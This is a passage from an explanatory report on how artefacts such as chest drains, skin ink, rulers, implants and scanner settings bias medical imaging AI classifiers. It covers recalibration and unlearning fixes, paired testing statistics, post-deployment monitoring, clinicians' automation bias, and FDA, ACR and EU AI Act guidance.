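The method also needed knowledge of drains, even though the search was automatic and Claude received no drain labels. The researchers used such labels to assemble 600 extra X-rays for calculating the direction and to choose the method's settings.

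Other experiments by Fel and colleagues show that a correction can fail if the whole network keeps training. In tests on bird photographs, penalising one direction led the network to encode the background along another, which the penalty did not affect. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps raised accuracy in the worst group from about 85% to 95%. Another method removed all the background information that a linear probe could detect in one layer, but a more flexible probe still identified the background with an AUROC above 0.98. A developer who checks an "unlearned" model only with a linear probe could therefore miss information that remains.

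### Recalibrating each group

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, published by Kina and Petersen in September 2026, treats a shortcut as a calibration problem. Ordinary training tends to match a model's probabilities to the disease rate in each group of images. If 75% of X-rays with a drain show a pneumothorax and 25% of those without do, the model learns a higher starting probability for the first group than for the second. When the model is used where pneumothorax is equally common in both groups, it will overestimate the probability for patients with a drain and underestimate it for those without.

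The remedy is to convert both groups to the same disease rate. If *r* is the model's original probability, *π*ᵍ the training rate in the image's group and *π*\* the common rate, the corrected probability *f* satisfies

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*} \times \frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}$$

An original probability of 0.6 is equivalent to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With a common rate of 50%, the correction divides these odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3 for an X-ray with a drain, giving odds of 0.5 and a probability of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. For an X-ray without a drain, it multiplies the original odds by 3, giving odds of 4.5 and a probability of 4.5/5.5 = 0.82.

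Kina and Petersen tested this approach on CheXpert images with the 75% and 25% rates. They fitted a separate correction curve for each group on validation images instead of using the formula directly. They weighted the images so that patients with and without the disease counted equally.

The researchers measured the AUROC in two ways. In the "agree" test, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no healthy patient did. In the "disagree" test, the patients with a pneumothorax had no drain and the healthy patients did. The Munich models failed on this second comparison. The DenseNet in the table has the same design as CheXNet. The other two models are foundation models whose internal weights they left unchanged.

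| Model | Agree, before | Disagree, before | Agree, after | Disagree, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

Before recalibration, the DenseNet ranked an untreated pneumothorax above a healthy lung with a drain only 23% of the time. Recalibration did not change the model's features, so they must already have contained real evidence of the disease, but the final prediction had been based mostly on the drain. The score in the "agree" test fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the drain had supplied much of the original score, not because the model had lost diagnostic skill.

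After recalibration, the "disagree" result was higher than the "agree" result for the two foundation models. The correction may have been too strong, so that the absence of a drain now made the models slightly more likely to diagnose the disease. Recalibration still has a practical advantage for such models, because unlearning has to change the features, which is impossible if a hospital uses a foundation model as supplied.

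Recalibration also did better than retraining the DenseNet's last layer on balanced data. The harmonic mean of the two AUROCs, which is low if either one is low, was 0.73 with recalibration and 0.56 with retraining. On a second dataset, SIIM-ACR, recalibration again gave the best results, even against a method that needed people to mark where the disease was. Kina and Petersen also applied the idea during training, by penalising differences in average score between X-rays with and without a drain. This worked best for MedImageInsight, but adding recalibration made the results slightly worse, for reasons they could not explain.

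The test sets had only 100 images each, or 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so an AUROC of 0.73 has a margin of error of roughly 0.14. Repeating the training ten times did not reduce this margin, because every run used the same test images.

Recalibration also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, and a mistake about this makes the error worse. If software mistook a heart-monitor lead for a drain in an untreated patient, an original probability of 0.6 would fall to 0.33 when it should have risen to 0.82. The drain detector that Kina and Petersen used to label CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, so such mistakes would not be rare unless the hospital recorded drains separately.

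Recalibration cannot work for an artefact missing from the training and validation images, because there is no disease rate to put into the formula and no images for fitting a curve. Balancing and unlearning also need examples of the artefact. A model that has unlearned drains may therefore respond to an unfamiliar pacemaker as it would have before.

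## How can the effect be measured before and during clinical use?

The most direct way to measure an artefact's effect is to give a classifier two images of each patient, one with the artefact and one without, and count how many diagnoses change. Detecting a 5-point fall in specificity this way can take several hundred benign cases. Once the classifier is in use, hospitals can check incoming images and compare the classifier's results with radiologists' reports, but both checks can miss a rare artefact. None of US professional guidance, US regulators' guidance or the EU AI Act requires a test with artefacts.

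### Test designs

The four main designs differ in what they compare and in what else could explain the result.

| Design | What the tester compares | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup comparison | Patients whose images contain the artefact and patients whose images do not | The groups may differ in disease, severity or treatment |
| Repeat imaging | Two images of the same patient | Angle, lighting or focus may also have changed |
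| Digital editing | An image and an edited copy | The edit may leave traces or look unlike the real artefact |
| Test at a new site | Performance at the original hospital and at another | Patients, disease rates, labels and machines all change together |

A subgroup comparison is the easiest design because a hospital can use images it already has, although someone must first record which ones contain the artefact. For *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, radiologists reviewed 6,248 chest X-rays of patients lying down and recorded any pneumothorax, its size and any chest tube. Knowing the size lets researchers compare similar pneumothoraces with and without a tube, but the patients may still differ in other ways. Labelling errors can also hide an effect, such as that of chest tubes.

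Imaging the same patient with and without an artefact, as in the 2019 ink experiment, removes differences between patients from the comparison. A third photograph, again without ink, would show how often the diagnosis changes just because someone retook the picture. The extra radiation makes this design unsuitable for most X-rays, but a computer can reconstruct one CT scan in two ways without exposing the patient again.

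Digital editing needs no second visit from the patient and works for drains and pacemakers. Because editing may leave traces that affect the AI's diagnosis, a tester can make a control edit, such as pasting a patch of ordinary skin where the ruler would go. If the control edit changes as many diagnoses as the ruler does, the editing probably caused the changes.

Testing a product at a new site shows whether it works on that hospital's patients, which is usually what the hospital cares about most. The test does not show why a product performs poorly. A better reference standard can at least reduce doubt about the labels. In the multi-cohort study, one group was made up of 166 patients who had a CT scan within 90 minutes of their X-ray, so the researchers could check the X-ray findings against a more detailed image.

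### Inserting artefacts into skin images

*A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) used a diffusion model to insert one artefact at a time, which produced matched pairs of images. It studied melanoma classifiers on three public collections (ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2) and found that they were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to other artefacts.

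Jin and Ghassemi also found that the classifiers depended on low-frequency features, which are broad areas of colour and shading rather than fine detail. This might partly explain why ink and patches, which change broad areas of colour, have a large effect, but the explanation may not apply to rulers, which consist mostly of thin lines. The public collections contain some of these artefacts, so the experiment does not distinguish learned shortcuts from reactions to something new.

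A simpler method is to cut artefacts out of real photographs and paste them onto other images. *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts* uses this method with gel bubbles, rulers and ink. As with the digital scale bars, the lighting on the pasted artefacts may not match the rest of the image.

The 2026 simulator OASIS avoids that mismatch by placing the artefact, such as a ruler, in the scene before producing the image. In *OASIS*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues built a three-dimensional model of skin with a growing lesion and used software that traces light to produce the picture, so the ruler and the skin are lit by the same light. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but they published the simulator as research, not as agency policy.

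OASIS can add colour charts, rulers, dark frames, hair and blood vessels, but not ink. The published set has 48,642 images, each with an exact outline of the lesion or artefact. Sizikova and colleagues tested whether the images helped train programs that outline lesions, and found improvements mainly on darker skin. They did not test diagnosis, because a simulated lesion has no biopsy result.

The simulator could still help with diagnostic tests. Sizikova and colleagues used its image pairs to train an editing program, which then added artefacts to real patients' photographs with few other visible changes. If those patients had biopsy results, a tester could compare the AI's diagnoses before and after the edit. The program was worse at removing rulers and colour charts from real photographs, so it is safer to add them to clean images.

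### Simulating faults in CT scans

A hospital that buys a commercial AI product usually cannot inspect the product's training images or weights. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (Highton, Chong and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that needs only the product's output and a small set of local scans on which an expert has marked the correct answer.

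The test program first estimates how strongly each point in the scan absorbs X-rays and removes existing noise. It then simulates the X-ray beam passing through the body, adds a fault and reconstructs the scan. It increases noise by reducing the number of simulated X-ray photons. It imitates an implant by placing a steel rod in the spine, which produces bright and dark streaks. It imitates movement by rotating the part of the body above or below a chosen slice.

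The program applies each fault at several levels of severity. If *M*₀ is the product's performance on the original scans and *M*ₛ its performance at severity *s*, the average loss is

$$D = \frac{\sum_s w_s (M_0 - M_s)}{\sum_s w_s}$$

The weight *w*ₛ sets how much each level counts. For noise, Highton and colleagues propose basing the weights on how common each level is in the dataset. Suppose a score of 0.90 falls to 0.85 with mild noise and to 0.60 with heavy noise, and mild noise is five times as common. The average loss is then (5 × 0.05 + 0.30)/6, or about 0.09.

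The researchers tried the method on programs that outline the liver, using 30 test scans. The three programs in the table were all trained on the same set of training scans.

| Program | Dice score on original scans | Loss with noise | Loss with metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic 3D-UNet | 0.808 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| 3D-UNet with a narrow brightness range | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.155 |
| nnU-Net | 0.962 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

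Limiting the range of brightness values made the 3D-UNet more accurate on ordinary scans but more vulnerable to both faults. Highton and colleagues think that noise pushed many values outside the range the model had been trained on. A hospital that chose between the two versions by their accuracy on ordinary scans would have picked the less robust one.

A product that resists one type of artefact may not resist another. The score of RetinaNet, a program that finds lung nodules, fell by only 0.001 with noise but by 0.228 with metal artefacts, from a starting score of 0.709 on a different measure.

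Highton and colleagues tested outlining and detection, so these figures do not measure how often a diagnosis would change. The simulated faults may also differ from real ones. The streaks around their largest simulated implants were more extensive than any in their lung scans. Soliman found that a simulated kernel change exaggerated the effect on nodule size but altered fine texture only about an eighth as much as a real change did.

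### A worked paired test

In a hypothetical example, a clinic photographs 200 benign lesions, each from a different patient, with and without ink. It then runs a melanoma classifier on both sets of photographs at the usual threshold.

| | Correct with ink | Flagged with ink |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct without ink** | 150 | 24 |
| **Flagged without ink** | 8 | 18 |

The classifier correctly cleared 174 lesions without ink and 158 with it, so specificity fell from 87% to 79%. Ink changed the result for 32 lesions, causing false alarms in 24 and removing them in the other 8.

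McNemar's test asks whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. If ink had no overall effect on specificity, each of the 32 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With *b* new false alarms and *c* removed ones, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(24-8)^2}{24+8} = 8.0$$

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Here the p-value is about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in specificity runs from about 3 to 13 percentage points. If only a few results change, an exact calculation that treats each change as a fair coin toss is more reliable than this formula.

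The same test works for the 2019 ink experiment, although the published totals do not show which moles' classifications changed. Ink raised the number of flagged moles from 17 to 58, so *b* − *c* is 41. The statistic is smallest if all 17 original false alarms disappeared and 58 new ones replaced them. Even then it is 41²/75, or 22.4, and a value at least that large would occur by chance in about two of every million experiments if ink had no effect.

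A harmful artefact can still produce a low statistic, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A report should therefore give the number of changes in each direction as well as the p-value. The clinic should also repeat the test on melanomas, where a change from flagged to unflagged means a missed cancer.

The number of pairs a clinic needs depends on the fall it wants to detect, *δ*, and on the share of lesions whose result changes in either direction, *ψ*. For a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, a standard approximation is

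$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a 5-point fall in specificity, *δ* is 0.05, and the formula gives these numbers:

| Share of benign lesions whose result changes | New false alarms | Removed false alarms | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 312 |
| 16% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 500 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 626 |

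In the invented example, 16% of results changed, so the clinic would need 500 benign lesions to reliably detect a 5-percentage-point fall in specificity. If it instead compared separate groups of lesions with and without ink, it would need about 820 in each group to detect a fall from 87% to 82%.

The clinic can run a smaller pilot to estimate how many results will change. Digital editing makes 500 pairs practical, while photographing that many patients twice, with and without real ink, would take much longer. A reasonable compromise is to edit a large set of images and photograph a smaller set of patients twice to check that the real artefact has a similar effect.

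### What heat maps can and cannot show

If the heat map for a melanoma prediction is brightest over a ruler, the tester has good reason to run a paired test, which can show whether the diagnosis would change without the ruler. Heat maps help little with scanner noise or a different reconstruction kernel, because these affect the whole image.

A map centred on the lesion does not prove sound reasoning either, because the classifier might be responding to ink that crosses the lesion or to the sharpness of the picture there.

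Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps and two other kinds of explanation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in training images so that they knew which models relied on them. The explanations were ineffective at revealing this reliance when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps could also suggest that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

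Heat maps are more useful when the tester already knows where the artefact is. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) trained some networks to recognise frontal X-rays using the original images, and others using copies without text. They measured how much each network's heat maps overlapped with the text. The overlap was smallest for the network trained on images in which software had replaced the text with a plausible background.

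The researchers also tested the networks directly by removing the text from the X-rays. The network trained on original X-rays became significantly less accurate, while the networks trained without text did well with either removal method. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of reliance than the earlier result, because it shows that the text affected the answers.

### Checking images as they arrive

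A hospital could try to screen out unsuitable images before they reach the classifier. Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, a free set of programs for chest X-rays, using data from 39 centres in seven countries. It standardises brightness, removes text, crops borders and marks unsuitable images for review. It was designed to clean research datasets, so its results are only a guide to how it would work in a clinic.

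AutoQC removed all the text from 88.5% of X-rays, part of it from 2.3% and none of it from 0.4%. Another 8.9% had no text. In about 0.5% of X-rays, AutoQC mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for text and painted over part of the lungs. These errors could hide signs of disease, so a hospital should keep the original image.

The check for poor image quality was much weaker. It caught only 34.0% of poor images, with a specificity of 96.7%. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 incoming X-rays were poor, the check would miss 33 of them and wrongly flag about 31 good ones.

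Most of the misses were images with scratches or missing pixels. When Selby and colleagues excluded these, sensitivity rose to 100% (95% confidence interval 97% to 100%). The program could therefore recognise blur, low contrast and wide borders, but not some less typical faults. A quality check can have the same weakness as the classifier it protects, and a pacemaker on a sharp, well-exposed X-ray would not count as poor quality.

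Metadata is not a reliable substitute for checking the image. Selby and colleagues checked one standard metadata field for the direction of the X-ray beam. It gave the direction for only 12,580 of 22,274 X-rays (56.5%). In 364 of those 12,580 (2.9%), it would have led software to label a side view as frontal.

Even correct metadata may not be enough, as Soliman's identically labelled CT scans showed. He proposes monitoring four pixel properties: noise, edge sharpness, the balance of fine and coarse detail, and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. On real CT scans, these properties identified the reconstruction kernel with an AUROC of about 0.95.

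A monitor of this kind might not need retraining for every manufacturer. Soliman trained a program on the nodule detector's internal features from three manufacturers' scans, and it distinguished soft from sharp kernels in a fourth manufacturer's scans with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. He has not yet shown that the four pixel measurements transfer equally well. They would also be poor at detecting a pen line or a small device, which hardly changes the average noise or sharpness.

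### Whether doctors catch the errors

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement, makes this check less reliable.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly.

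Wrong AI results can mislead dermatologists too. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) showed clinicians AI results altered to favour a wrong diagnosis. The altered results misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

Radiologists' experience may not reliably protect against AI errors. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Wrong AI predictions worsened their performance, and years of experience did not reliably predict who would benefit from the software.

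These were experiments, and some contained more errors than a doctor would expect from an approved product. None tested whether doctors become more sceptical of the software when they can see ink or a ruler in the image. They might, but only if they know that such marks can affect it. Training could teach them this for visible artefacts, but would not help them notice an invisible difference between scanners.

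As a precaution, doctors can record their own diagnosis before seeing the software's result, much as the Queensland study withheld the software's score until after the consultation. This provides an independent opinion but loses some of the time the software was meant to save.

### Comparing results with reports

After installation, a hospital can compare the software's results with radiologists' reports. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI for this purpose. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry measures how often these findings agree with the software's results. Participating hospitals can examine the disagreements and compare their results with national figures. The registry covers software for detecting pneumothorax, fluid around the lung and badly positioned tubes, among other uses.

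Agreement with the radiologist's report is weaker evidence that the software was right if the radiologist saw its result first. If a pacemaker causes a false alarm and the radiologist accepts it, the registry will record agreement. The registry may also record a disagreement that did not occur if the language model misreads a report.

The effect of a rare artefact is hard to detect in overall error rates. Suppose a new device appears in 2% of disease-free X-rays and raises the false alarm rate in those images from 10% to 50%. The overall false alarm rate rises from 10% to only 10.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a hospital would need about 23,000 disease-free X-rays from before the device appeared and as many from after. Comparing disease-free X-rays with and without the device would require only about 20 of each.

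The hospital can make this comparison only if someone records the device. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* included such a step in a simulated monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products at two large NHS institutions in Britain. The simulation used X-rays chosen to cover differences in age, sex, season and other factors, including whether local staff could see an artefact. A hospital could do the same with a few hundred X-rays each month, without labelling all of them.

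Soliman adds that a fall in agreement does not show what caused it. The hospital may have received sicker patients, or a technician may have changed a scanner setting. Monitoring the images as well as the results would help to distinguish these causes.

### Professional guidance and law

The most detailed guidance for US hospitals is the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the American College of Radiology wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and approved in May 2026. It recommends that local experts agree on what counts as acceptable performance, with measures suited to the relevant patients and types of examination, before they test a product on local data. It also recommends continued monitoring and an up-to-date list of every model in use.

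The College expects doctors to understand how image quality, scanning protocol and manufacturer can affect a result. Technologists who work with the software should be able to assess the quality of its input images and correct any problems. The College also encourages manufacturers to explain why their software rejects an image.

None of this requires hospitals to test how artefacts affect the software. The practice parameter does not mention ink, rulers or implants, and the College states that it is not a legal standard of care. Hospitals could still use it as a framework for an artefact test. For example, a hospital could decide before testing to reject a product if a pacemaker in the image lowers specificity by more than 5 percentage points. In its announcement, the College also tells sites to define "stop rules" for switching software off, but the practice parameter sets none.

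Accreditation may give these recommendations more weight. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the American College of Radiology will begin its program with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. It will assess areas including local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring.

The FDA's main document for manufacturers on the whole life of an AI product is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025. The agency marks it as nonbinding and not for implementation, so it cannot require an artefact test. The FDA has placed the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of a guidance agenda. Taylor (2026) reported in October in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

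The FDA's guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan in advance, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This guidance is also nonbinding.

An updated model may respond differently to the same mark, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The College recommends that manufacturers notify customers before installing a new version. A hospital that has kept its image pairs could then rerun the test within hours, provided it has not shared the pairs with the manufacturer for training.

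Rules for general-purpose models are less developed. The College noted in the practice parameter that models that interpret a whole image, rather than perform one task, were not marketed for patient care in the United States. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices based on generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in their surroundings. An unfamiliar implant or scanner could reasonably count as such an inconsistency, but the article does not mention artefacts or prescribe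 a test for them. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that users can remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.
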